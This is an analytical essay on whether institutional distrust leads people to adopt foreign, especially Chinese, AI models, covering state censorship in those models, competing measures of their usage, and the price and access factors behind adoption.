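# Why people who distrust institutions adopt foreign AI models, and what values travel with them

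## What the question is and what it takes to answer it

An AI model is foreign to its user when a company or laboratory in another country developed it. Germans who use ChatGPT are using a foreign model, as are Americans who use DeepSeek and students in China who get around the block on ChatGPT that the authorities began imposing in February 2023. Chinese models have become common outside China since early 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model. One possible explanation is distrust. People who have lost confidence in their own government, media or technology companies may turn to a foreign product, and may take in its political outlook too. Another is that Chinese models are cheap, capable and easy to get.

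A model's answers can depend on where it comes from. In Axios' *How DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed in our hands-on test* (2025), a reporter asked three chatbots "What happened in China on June 4, 1989?" ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, described the violent crackdown on the pro-democracy protests in Tiananmen Square. The DeepSeek app replied that it could not answer. The third chatbot, run by the American search company Perplexity, also used DeepSeek's model but described the massacre about as frankly as ChatGPT did. All three gave much the same answer about the origins of COVID-19.

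Newer models are less consistent. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) asked Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, about the same date. The model suggested changing the topic, though it gave a detailed evaluation of Donald Trump on request. Opper's *What happened in the Tiananmen Square 1989?* is an undated transcript from a software vendor's tool in which six models debate one question. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer, while two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1, described the killings much as the American models did. Each model had read the others' answers, which may have made their accounts more alike, although the Kimi and GLM texts both present their account as one they had already given. Knowing that a model is Chinese is not enough to predict its answer, because the developer, the version and the company that runs the model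 all matter.

### How a model comes to have a political outlook

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The developer then trains the model on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions, keeps a certain tone and refuses certain requests. This later stage is often called alignment.

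Both stages give a model dispositions, or stable tendencies in how it responds, such as refusing a topic, favouring a viewpoint or agreeing with the user. These can form without anyone intending them, because a model whose training text mostly gives one account of an event will tend to reproduce it. Osmonbekov (2026) describes in Fortune a *Nature* study that found Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data. Two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave more favourable answers about Beijing in Chinese than in English.

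Other dispositions are deliberate. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require these systems to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) defines censorship with such rules in mind, as restrictions on content that a government mandates and companies are compelled to carry out.

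Hard censorship is refusing to answer a question, or deleting the answer, because the topic is politically sensitive. Soft censorship is giving an answer that omits, deflects from or reframes the sensitive facts. For example, when Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". A reader who has never heard of the firewall cannot tell that the answer left it out.

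A refusal alone does not show that a state is censoring a model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how Chinese, Russian and Western models answered questions about political figures. Among the Western models, Google's Gemini refused most often, and it was markedly more reluctant to discuss Western politicians. Yaqiu Wang, a free-expression researcher quoted in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, thinks the comparison is misleading because American restrictions typically aim at safety and are in principle open to public debate, whereas the Chinese state imposes its own with no avenue for appeal. That is a fair reason to judge the two differently, but a user who sees only a refusal still has to guess what caused it.

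### Hosted services and open weights

Most people use AI models as hosted services. The model runs on the servers of its developer or another company, and people reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface. The host can add components that are not part of the model's weights, such as instructions that precede every conversation or a filter that checks its answers.

AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) records what looks like such a filter. On the night of 17 November 2026, the site's testers asked DeepSeek, in Spanish, whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The chatbot found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them correctly, including the Chinese internet regulator's campaign against "extreme feminism". Then the text vanished and a one-line refusal replaced it. This was one night's testing by a small site,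 but *Echoes of Power* (2025), a comparison of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, had noted the same behaviour more than a year earlier. The model was evidently able to produce the answer, and something outside it most likely withdrew the text.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), profiles four Chinese families of open-weight models. Most leading American companies keep their main models closed. Open-source is a stricter term than open-weight. ChinaFile points out that DeepSeek does not release its training code and other materials that outsiders would need to reproduce the model's development.

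Someone who runs a model's weights on their own machine avoids the developer's filter and keeps their conversations off the developer's servers, but still gets whatever training put into the weights. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises tests of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, by the public research project SpeechMap. In these tests, the downloadable Qwen3 models already censored criticism of China. The commercial version, Qwen-Max, returned so many errors that SpeechMap suspected a further layer of censorship in the programming interface.

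Lingua Sinica, a publication that follows Chinese media, reports that a commentator named Seitz thinks European countries should run Chinese models on European servers. This would address a distrustful buyer's worries about where the data goes and who can switch the service off, but it would not change the dispositions in the model's weights.

Changing a model's weights means training it further or modifying it in some other way, which produces a derivative model. Perplexity did this within weeks of R1's release and said that its version removed political censorship and pro-Beijing bias. A model hosted by another company may therefore differ from the original in its weights as well as its filters, and a comparison like the one in Axios cannot by itself separate the effects of the two.

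In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another by using the other model's outputs as training data. This doesn't require access to the other model's weights. According to HRIC, the head of the White House science office has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, to develop Kimi K3. If he is right, a Chinese model learned part of its behaviour from an American one, and a company's location is not enough to tell where its model's dispositions came from.

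### Measuring distrust

Institutional distrust is low confidence in the bodies that hold authority in a society, such as government, courts, news media, universities and large companies. Surveys usually measure it with trust scales. For *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Respondents could choose a lot of trust, some, not too much or none, and the published figures combine the first two answers into one group and the last two into another.

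Asking people whether they trust a government to regulate AI is only a partial measure of their distrust in institutions. The question concerns one task, and a person may doubt a government's competence at that task without thinking the government corrupt. Answers also reflect party loyalty. In March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office, more Republicans than Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. Researchers also can't tell from an answer about regulation which chatbot the respondent uses.

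An anti-establishment audience is a narrower group, people who see the bodies in authority as a self-serving elite. Researchers often approximate it by low political trust, by belief in conspiracy theories or by support for populist parties. The last of these requires a decision about which parties are populist, and Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) sets out a current method for Europe. Pew counts a party as populist when at least two of three expert sources do:

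- The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asked 609 political scientists in late 2024 to rate parties from 0 to 10 on two things: whether "the people" or elected politicians should take the most important decisions, and how prominent anti-elite rhetoric is in the party's appeals. Pew averages the two and requires 7.0 or more.
- The Populism and Political Parties Expert Survey (POPPA) of 2023 averages five ratings, also from 0 to 10. They cover how far a party treats politics as a moral struggle between good and bad, sees ordinary people as indivisible, sees their interest as a single one, wants sovereignty to lie with them alone, and opposes elites. The threshold is again 7.0.
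- The PopuList is a classification that country specialists and comparative experts reach together, without a numerical score.

Four of the parties that qualify show how differently they can get there.

| Party | Chapel Hill anti-elitism | POPPA populism | PopuList |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative for Germany | 8.5 | 8.8 | Populist |
| Vox (Spain) | 6.3 | 7.2 | Populist |
| Fidesz (Hungary) | 4.8 | 8.8 | Populist |
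| Communist Party of Greece | 7.7 | 7.5 | Not listed as populist |

Five of the eleven right-wing parties on the list miss the Chapel Hill threshold and qualify through the other two sources. Fidesz misses it by a wide margin, probably because it was governing Hungary when the experts gave their scores, and a party in power has less reason to attack the people in charge. Brothers of Italy, Lega and the Dutch Party for Freedom were also in government when Pew asked its AI questions in early 2025, so their voters may have trusted the national government a good deal. Party support is a reasonable proxy for distrust of domestic authority when the party is in opposition, as Alternative for Germany was, but a poor one when it governs.

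Pew's list also changes between years. Forza Italia and the Hungarian party Jobbik were on the 2025 version, which used a different second source, but are not on the 2026 one. It is therefore safest to compare years one party at a time.

### Three groups with different grievances

Public debate tends to run together three sets of people whose distrust has different objects.

Populist or alienated citizens of rich democracies distrust authority at home, but they don't necessarily look to China. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe trust the European Union less than other people do to regulate AI, and generally trust the United States more. They also have more confidence in Trump, although Pew Research Center reports that this confidence fell in several countries between 2025 and 2026. If distrust of Brussels pushes these voters toward any foreign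 model, an American one seems more likely than a Chinese one.

Publics and governments that distrust the United States are a separate case. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) bases the finding in its title on a survey of three dozen countries. In Canada, the share of people who call the United States a reliable partner fell from 83% in 2022 to 35% in 2026. People who distrust the United States can still trust their own country. In Indonesia, 74% of people trust their own country to regulate AI, and more trust China to do it than trust the United States. Governments in this group can also act for themselves. HRIC describes a 29-country body for AI cooperation, headquartered in Shanghai, that China launched in July 2026.

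Developers who distrust closed American companies have a third complaint, which is partly technical. They want models they can inspect, adapt and run without a supplier's permission. ChinaFile found a popular Reddit meme in which a small swordsman labeled "CHINESE AI LABS" faces a giant labeled "CLOSED SOURCE BIG TECH". This counts as institutional distrust because large companies are institutions, but a programmer who resents OpenAI may still trust courts and newspapers. Many people in the same forums express no distrust of anyone. One wrote "I would just like some computer plz" after tiring of the arguments about Chinese politics.

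Evidence about one group therefore applies poorly to another. Download counts for Qwen mostly reflect what developers do, so they cannot show how German populist voters choose a chatbot. A poll showing that Canadians have turned against Washington doesn't measure their trust in Canadian institutions.

### The four links

For distrust to spread foreign values through AI, four things have to be true:

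1. Distrust leads to adoption. People choose a foreign model because of whom they distrust, and would not have chosen it for price and access alone.
2. The model carries dispositions that differ from those of the model they would otherwise have used.
3. These dispositions survive any modification that the model undergoes on its way to the user.
4. They reach the user in real conversations and affect what the user believes or does.

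Each link can fail while the others hold, and the first is the easiest to do without. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Airbnb and Uber use Qwen. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on Chinese language models, says developers around the world build their own products on such models, with low cost a main reason. A customer of one of those products may never learn which model it uses, so Chinese dispositions could reach that person through the later links even if distrust played no part. To show that distrust does play a part, researchers would have to ask the same people whom they trust and which model they use, and compare those who face similar prices and access. Direct evidence of that kind is scarce.

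The second link depends on the American model that the user gave up. A model that leans toward Beijing on some question makes no difference if the American model leans the same way in that language, or if both answer alike, as the three chatbots in the Axios test did on COVID-19. The third link hardly matters for someone who uses DeepSeek's own app, since nobody has altered the model in between, but it may be decisive for someone who uses a derivative.

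The fourth link depends on whether users ask sensitive questions and on the form of the answers they get. A model's dispositions about Taiwan do not reach a shopper who only asks where a parcel is, and the technology editor Carl Franzen told ChinaFile that most business use is of that sort. Unlike an open refusal, a smooth answer that omits awkward facts does not alert the user that something is missing.

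The losses compound, so if half the cases that reach each link pass it, one in sixteen completes the chain. Agreement between users and their model is weak evidence that the last link holds, because people may pick a chatbot that already shares their views. To separate the model's influence from this selection, researchers have to assign models to people at random and measure their opinions before and after they use them.

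## How much foreign models are used, and where

In most of the world, using a chatbot already means using a foreign model, usually an American one. But Chinese models lead open-weight downloads by a wide margin. Both are true because researchers count different things: visits to chatbot websites, each chatbot's share of use within a country, downloads of model files, and the amount of text that developers send through an intermediary. The first of the four links is that distrust leads to adoption, and these counts measure only the adoption.

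### Visits to chatbot websites

The broadest comparison comes from the American research organisation RAND. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) used estimates from the web-traffic company Similarweb to track seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services in 135 countries between April 2024 and August 2025. It included only services that came from a major company, ranked among the hundred best models on a public site and drew more than a million visits a month.

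Monthly visits to these sites more than tripled over the period, to nearly 8.2 billion, and American services received about 93% of the August 2025 total. Visits to Chinese sites rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, mostly because of DeepSeek, and the Chinese share rose from 3% to 13%. By August that share had fallen to about 6%, partly because American sites had kept growing. But 6% of 8.2 billion is roughly 490 million visits, still more than three times the December figure.

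The Chinese share rose in every one of the 135 countries after R1 came out, but by very different amounts. It rose from 5.1% in 2024 to 35.3% in 2025 in Yemen, and from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States. Chinese services passed 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11. The largest gains were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America, and the smallest were mainly in Europe, Australia, East Asia and South Asia. Price, access and politics could each explain this pattern.

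These worldwide figures mix foreign use with domestic use. The Chinese 6% includes people in China who visit Chinese sites, and the American 93% includes Americans on ChatGPT. Wang and Siler-Evans found that services from all other countries received just 0.15% of visits, so outside the United States and China, almost anyone who opens a chatbot website is using a foreign model. A German who distrusts the German government is usually choosing between an American chatbot and a Chinese one, and most people choose the American one.

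Counts of website visits leave out phone apps, the programming interfaces through which businesses connect their own software to a model, and models that people run on their own machines. Programming interfaces account for a large share of business at some companies. Anthropic, for example, earned about 85% of its revenue through its interface. Leaving out models run locally probably makes the Chinese share look too small, because most leading American models are closed and can't be run that way. As one indication of local use, Wang and Siler-Evans cite figures for Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, on which American and Chinese models were about level.

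Similarweb also counts visits by website and cannot tell which model answered. RAND classifies Perplexity as American, so a visit answered by Perplexity's derivative of DeepSeek R1 would count as American. RAND could not check Similarweb's sampling methods for bias because the company keeps them secret.

The evidence for apps is thinner. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store within days of its launch in January 2025, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025). But a high chart ranking reflects a burst of interest and doesn't show how many people kept using the app. By June 2025, people had installed DeepSeek only about a tenth as often as ChatGPT and Gemini combined, according to figures from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower that Wang and Siler-Evans cite. This is the same order of magnitude as the website share, which suggests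 that leaving out apps does not badly distort RAND's result.

### DeepSeek's share in each country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market is highest in China (89%), Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%). Microsoft also estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions. Use is low in North America and Europe, and minimal in Israel and South Korea.

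The report's data on AI use start from telemetry, the usage data that devices and software send to Microsoft. The company adjusts them for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. It describes this method for its estimates of how many people use AI at all, but gives no separate method for DeepSeek's share. The 89% figure for China calls for caution because it leaves little room for the twelve other Chinese services that RAND tracked, each with more than a million visits a month. Microsoft may have counted only some of them.

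A chatbot can have a large share of a country's AI market and still have few users. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that few people in Belarus or Cuba use AI of any kind. Microsoft put AI use in the Global South at 14.1% of working-age people in late 2025. At that rate, a chatbot with half of a country's market would reach about 7% of its working-age population.

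DeepSeek's 43% share in Russia leaves more than half of the market to other services. Microsoft doesn't say which ones, so its figures can't show how many Russians use American models despite the restrictions on them. That number would be just as relevant to the question of distrust as the number who use DeepSeek.

Microsoft competes with DeepSeek. Its Copilot is one of the seven American services in RAND's count, and ClickOrlando reports that in 2025 Microsoft banned its employees from using DeepSeek. It is hard to say which way this interest would push the numbers, because Microsoft might want DeepSeek to look weak to customers and threatening to American policymakers. Outsiders cannot check by repeating the calculation, because the telemetry is private. The geography is still believable, since RAND's traffic data come from a different company and show a similar pattern, with large gains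 in Russia and Africa and small ones in Europe. The exact percentages are less certain.

These figures are also getting old. Microsoft's reports of May and September 2026 concentrate on how many people use AI at all, and the second covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). But the May report, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), shows that AI use is growing quickly in several countries where DeepSeek was strong. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia. If DeepSeek has only kept its share of AI users in these countries, it has still gained many users.

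### Downloads of open-weight models

Developers mostly download model weights from Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts more than two million models. Anyone can publish a model there, and the site counts how often people or programs download it. These counts do not include closed models such as GPT and Claude.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and assigns each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million, about four-fifths of the Chinese total.

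The climb in downloads may look steeper than it was, because Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the daily counts through July 2025 but added up the raw numbers from August 2025. Chinese models took the lead almost exactly when the method changed. The lead itself is probably real, because Chinese models gained just as clearly in two measures that do not depend on download counts: the number of new derivative models and the traffic on a service for developers.

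Other published figures for the Chinese share of downloads are much lower, and they disagree with each other. The two best known are 41%, from Hugging Face's spring review of activity on the site (2026), and 17.1%, from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025). The first covers February 2025 to February 2026, when the American share was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. The second is based on Hugging Face's own download logs for the year to August 2025, which put the American share at 15.8%.

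The American and Chinese shares are both more than twice as large in Hugging Face's figures as in those of Longpre and colleagues, which suggests that the two sources divide by different totals. Timing may explain part of the gap. The year that Longpre and colleagues studied began in August 2024, so nearly half of it fell before the release of R1, and it ended before Qwen's strongest months. But if timing were the main reason, the American share should have fallen as the Chinese share rose.

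Longpre and colleagues credit each download to whoever uploaded the model, and many uploaders have no country. Unaffiliated individuals account for 33.8% of the downloads in their recent year, and international or online groups for another 23.8%. Of the remaining 42.4%, China's 17.1% makes up 40% and the American 15.8% makes up 37%, which almost exactly matches Hugging Face's figures. Hugging Face doesn't explain how it counts uploaders without a country. But its Chinese and American shares add up to 77.5%, leaving only 22.5% for everyone else, while uploaders without a country account for 57.6% in Longpre's data. Hugging Face therefore most likely left them out or credited their models to someone else.

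Many of those uploaders republish other people's work. One group, lmstudio-community, which repackages well-known models to run on ordinary computers, had 16.4% of all downloads in the recent year. If someone downloads its copy of a Qwen model, which is Chinese, the download does not count as Chinese under this rule. The 17% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much people use Chinese-made models, and a better measure of how much Chinese organisations themselves distribute.

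The other counting rules differ too. Longpre and colleagues include models that generate images or recognise speech, count only models less than a year old, and allow each user one download per model per day. Lambert and Brand count every request for a file, but only for language models. The share calculated from their totals for March 2025 and March 2026, which covers the year between, is higher than any of the others. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) get another figure by counting downloads of recently released models for up to a year after each one's release.

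| Source | Period | What it counts | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | Models of all types under a year old, credited to the uploader | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The same, without uploaders who have no country | August 2024 to August 2025 | As above | 40% | 37% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads on the whole site, with no stated rule for uploaders without a country | 41% | 36.5% |
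| Praas and colleagues | 2025 | Recent models, up to a year after release | Over 45% | Not given |
| Lambert and Brand | March 2025 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models, every request | 62% | 32% |

The last row is the most relevant to a question about political content because it covers only models that write text and attributes each one to the company that made it. But repeated downloads inflate this row more than the others.

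### Small models and automatic downloads

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* found that very small models, those with fewer than a billion parameters, account for 83% of all-time downloads. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* adds that this figure covers only models whose publishers state a size. Models with more than 100 billion parameters, including the famous ones, account for about 1% of downloads.

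Many of the small models cannot hold a conversation. The clearest example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. Search tools often use it. Models of this kind don't write answers, so they cannot censor them. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, three-quarters of the total that Lambert and Brand found over more than two years for all the language models they counted.

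Their count leaves such models out, but small models dominate it as well, and Qwen's overall lead comes mainly from its small models. By May 2026 Qwen3-0.6B, with about 600 million parameters, had 108 million downloads, compared with 25 million for DeepSeek R1. The most downloaded model was American in every size class from 7 billion to 250 billion parameters, and Chinese in the two smallest classes and the largest.

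Automated software tests account for part of this. When programmers change a piece of software, a server often runs tests on the new version, and if the software uses a language model, the tests may download one afresh each time. Programmers choose small models for this because they load quickly. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose tests regularly download an old model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve a million customers with that copy.

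Under these rules, American models can lead in visits while Chinese models lead in downloads. Suppose 100,000 people in an imaginary country each open a chatbot website 20 times a month, and none of them downloads a model. If 93,000 use ChatGPT and 7,000 use DeepSeek, the American model gets 1.86 million visits a month and the Chinese one gets 140,000.

The country also has 100 developers. Sixty of them work with a small Qwen model, and each one's automated tests download it ten times a day, for a total of 18,000 downloads in a 30-day month. The other forty work with Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta, and each downloads it once a day, for a total of 1,200. Chinese models have 7% of the visits and 94% of the downloads. If the site counts only one download per user per day, the Qwen total drops to 1,800 and the Chinese share to 60%, even though the developers' behaviour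 hasn't changed. If one of the sixty runs a shopping assistant for 50,000 customers on a single copy of Qwen, those customers' use of it isn't counted in either the visits or the downloads.

It is unknown how much each of these effects contributes to the real figures, but later data show that Qwen's growth has continued. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's downloads at about two billion in the first seven months of 2026, some 55 times those of Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. People who study censorship may have given Kimi K3 more attention, but developers are far more likely to be working with a Qwen model.

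### Traffic from developers

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. It counts the tokens that models read and write, which measures actual use more closely than counting downloads does. Shares calculated from its data vary a great deal depending on which total is used. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models' share of the tokens that open models processed on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Wang and Siler-Evans cite a share of about 16% for August 2025.

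Five months of growth can't explain a gap this wide. In June 2025 DeepSeek's models alone had as much as 75.6% of open-model tokens, so the 16% makes sense only as a share of a larger total that includes closed models. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, also based on token counts, gives a higher figure for late 2025. The 72.7% leaves out closed American models, which make up most of the American industry, so it is not China's share of all AI use.

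The term "global usage" overstates what the data that ARY News describes can show. Singapore ranked second in the world by tokens, ahead of Germany and China. It has only about six million people, so its rank probably reflects where companies hold their accounts more than how much its residents use chatbots. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter as a source because they found its range of models and its user base too limited, and its figures skewed toward models that developers cannot easily reach elsewhere. A company that uses only OpenAI's models, for example, has little need for an intermediary such as OpenRouter.

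Counting tokens also gives the most weight to the heaviest users. A program that rewrites code all night can process more text than thousands of people asking for recipes. This may be why the rankings change so fast. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of open-model tokens by the next month, while Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero between January and August 2025. These shifts seem to reflect developers switching to cheaper or better models, since their confidence in governments is unlikely to have changed as quickly.

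### What the counts leave out about users

None of these sources records a user's politics or level of trust. A researcher could compare DeepSeek's share in each country with the average level of trust found in surveys, but that would not show who within a country uses DeepSeek. Russia's 43% could come from people who admire the government, people who despise it, or people who use DeepSeek for reasons unrelated to politics, such as homework.

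In the United States, Chinese services received 4.4% of chatbot website visits from January to August 2025. That share puts a rough upper limit on the effect of distrust in American institutions. Even if distrust had prompted every one of those visits, its effect across the public as a whole would be small.

Distrust could still have a large effect within a small group. If distrustful Americans make 10% of all visits, send 44% of theirs to Chinese sites such as DeepSeek, and nobody else uses those sites, the national figure is 4.4%. The figure is the same if everyone, trusting or not, sends 4.4% of their visits to those sites. Traffic data cannot distinguish between these cases, although the first would be strong evidence that distrust leads to adoption and the second would be evidence against it.

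## Price, access and the risk of being cut off

People can choose a Chinese chatbot for reasons other than distrust. It may cost less, work well in their language, come with their phone, or be the only good one that accepts accounts from their country. The more these reasons explain differences in adoption between countries, the less distrust is needed to explain them.

### Price, language and diplomacy

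Wang and Siler-Evans examined whether price, language coverage or government efforts to promote AI abroad explain why some countries use Chinese chatbots more than others. They concluded that none of the three meaningfully explains the pattern.

In July 2025, developers using models through a programming interface typically paid between a sixth and a quarter as much for Chinese models as for comparable American ones. DeepSeek R1, for example, cost $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $8 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But most people who visit a chatbot's website pay nothing. All the leading services had a free version, and the roughly 98% of ChatGPT users who relied on it would have saved no money by moving to DeepSeek.

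The free versions weren't equal, though. ChatGPT allowed 25 free messages an hour and Grok ten queries every two hours, while Wang and Siler-Evans list no such limits for the Chinese services. Their statistics also suggest that money matters. Before R1, a country's income per person had no relationship with its use of Chinese chatbots (r = −0.04). Afterwards, poorer countries used them more (r = −0.25), even when the analysis controlled for earlier use and political freedom. The correlation is weak, and income by itself accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries. It also doesn't prove that price is the reason, because people in poorer countries buy different phones and may have fewer American services to choose from.

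Wang and Siler-Evans ruled out language as a key driver of adoption because neither the US nor China has a clear lead in the number of languages its developers claim to support. The count was 119 for Alibaba's Qwen3, 111 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 102 for DeepSeek R1 and between 50 and 75 for GPT-4.1. They acknowledge, however, that a model may be fluent in one language on its list and barely usable in another. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100, and Microsoft thinks this improvement helped AI use grow quickly there in 2025. A similar difference between DeepSeek and ChatGPT in Amharic could affect which one Ethiopians choose, but a count of supported languages wouldn't show it.

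For diplomacy, they searched embassy websites and found 401 Chinese announcements about AI cooperation since 2015, compared with 304 American ones. They doubt that such announcements affect which chatbot people open at home. That seems right, but it is a judgement, and they did not check whether countries with more announcements used Chinese chatbots more.

Wang and Siler-Evans think people everywhere began using Chinese models mainly because R1 had nearly caught up with the American ones. This explains the timing, but not why use rose more in some countries than in others, since R1 was as capable in the United States as in Yemen. They suggest that geopolitical alignment played a secondary role, because the gains were larger in countries politically close to China and smaller among American allies. They leave open what drives users' choices, and they did not test whether people could get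 American chatbots.

### Where American chatbots are hard to get

OpenAI offers ChatGPT only in certain countries, and its *ChatGPT Supported Countries* warns that it may suspend the accounts of people who use it elsewhere. OpenAI also blocks users whose payment method comes from an unsupported country. VPNCentral's *9 Countries Where ChatGPT is Not Available* names Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. VPNCentral, a website about getting around such blocks, is not an authoritative source, but Belarus is missing from OpenAI's list. American sanctions also restrict trade and payments with Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran, to different degrees.

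DeepSeek's strongest markets outside China match these countries closely. Besides its large shares in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, it had about 25% of the market in Iran and 23% in Syria, according to ClickOrlando. In Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, it had between 11% and 14%. Microsoft attributes this to restrictions on American services in many of these places, and to DeepSeek being free and not requiring a credit card. If someone in Havana uses DeepSeek because they can't sign up for ChatGPT, their choice isn't evidence of whom they trust.

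People can get around the restrictions, however, with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country so that they appear to be there. Kolomychenko (2026) cites an April 2026 survey in which more than half of Russians aged 18 to 45 admitted to using VPNs. In a September poll of 1,600 Russian adults reported by the state news agency TASS, ChatGPT was the most popular AI service at 27%, ahead of the Russian YandexGPT (23%) and DeepSeek (20%).

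Network data give a very different ranking. www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026) reports figures from the analytics arm of the mobile operator Beeline for the first quarter of 2026: 67% for Yandex's assistant Alice, 29% for DeepSeek and 7% for ChatGPT. The two sources cover different months, but VPNs probably explain much of the gap. An operator usually can't see which website a customer visits through a VPN, so it would miss many ChatGPT users. Microsoft's 43% for DeepSeek in Russia could also be too high if its data place Russian VPN users in another country.

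Russians who use a VPN to reach ChatGPT reveal more about their preferences than those who use whatever works without one, but they may simply think ChatGPT is better.

### Chatbots built into phones

ClickOrlando also reports that in many places DeepSeek's popularity correlated with its being the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Microsoft's report gives no figure for this correlation. It describes Huawei as a partner that promotes DeepSeek in Africa and builds it into telecom services.

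Huawei's phones probably explain little of DeepSeek's adoption outside China. Counterpoint Research's *Huawei says its AI phone has 'emotions' trained by DeepSeek* (2025) reports that 95% of the phones Huawei shipped in 2024 went to China. Honor, another Chinese brand, added DeepSeek to its assistant only on certain phones in China, according to *HONOR Adds DeepSeek-R1 Support For Devices In China* (2025).

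A more likely candidate is Transsion, the Chinese company behind the Tecno, Infinix and itel brands. It sold 47% of the smartphones shipped in Africa in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech-ish's *TRANSSION still dominates Africa's smartphone market, but HONOR can't be ignored*. Each phone comes with a voice and text assistant, and the manufacturer chooses which model it uses. Infinix (2025) added DeepSeek R1 to its Folax assistant through an update for phones that run version 14.5 or later of its software. Owners of these phones don't have to install DeepSeek's app, but they do have to switch on a "Deep Thinking Mode", so DeepSeek is not quite the default. GizGuide's *TECNO unveils DeepSeek R1 support for devices* (2025) reports that Tecno replaced Google's Gemini with DeepSeek in its assistant. Tecno gave no reason for the change, which moved its customers from an American model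 to a Chinese one without their choosing it.

Preinstallation can't directly explain RAND's results, because asking Folax a question doesn't count as a visit to DeepSeek's website. At most, people may have visited the site after getting to know DeepSeek through their phones.

### Why companies choose Chinese models

Price matters much more to companies, since they pay for every token. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, compares DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at $3.48 per million tokens of output, with Anthropic's Fable 5, at $50. A company whose software agents write 200 million tokens a month would pay $696 for DeepSeek's model and $10,000 for Anthropic's. Fable is the stronger model, though, so the comparison is skewed in DeepSeek's favor. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* gives a fairer comparison, in which GLM-5.2, from the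 Chinese company Z.ai, came within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a test of agents' abilities at about a fifth of the cost. Wang and Siler-Evans found a similar cost gap a year earlier.

Several companies have explained their choices in public. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) covers Airbnb, Siemens and the delivery company DoorDash. In *Meet the American techies*, Chan and O'Brien (2026) interviewed Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Information reports on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes derivative models that Thomson Reuters and the legal software company Harvey built for themselves.

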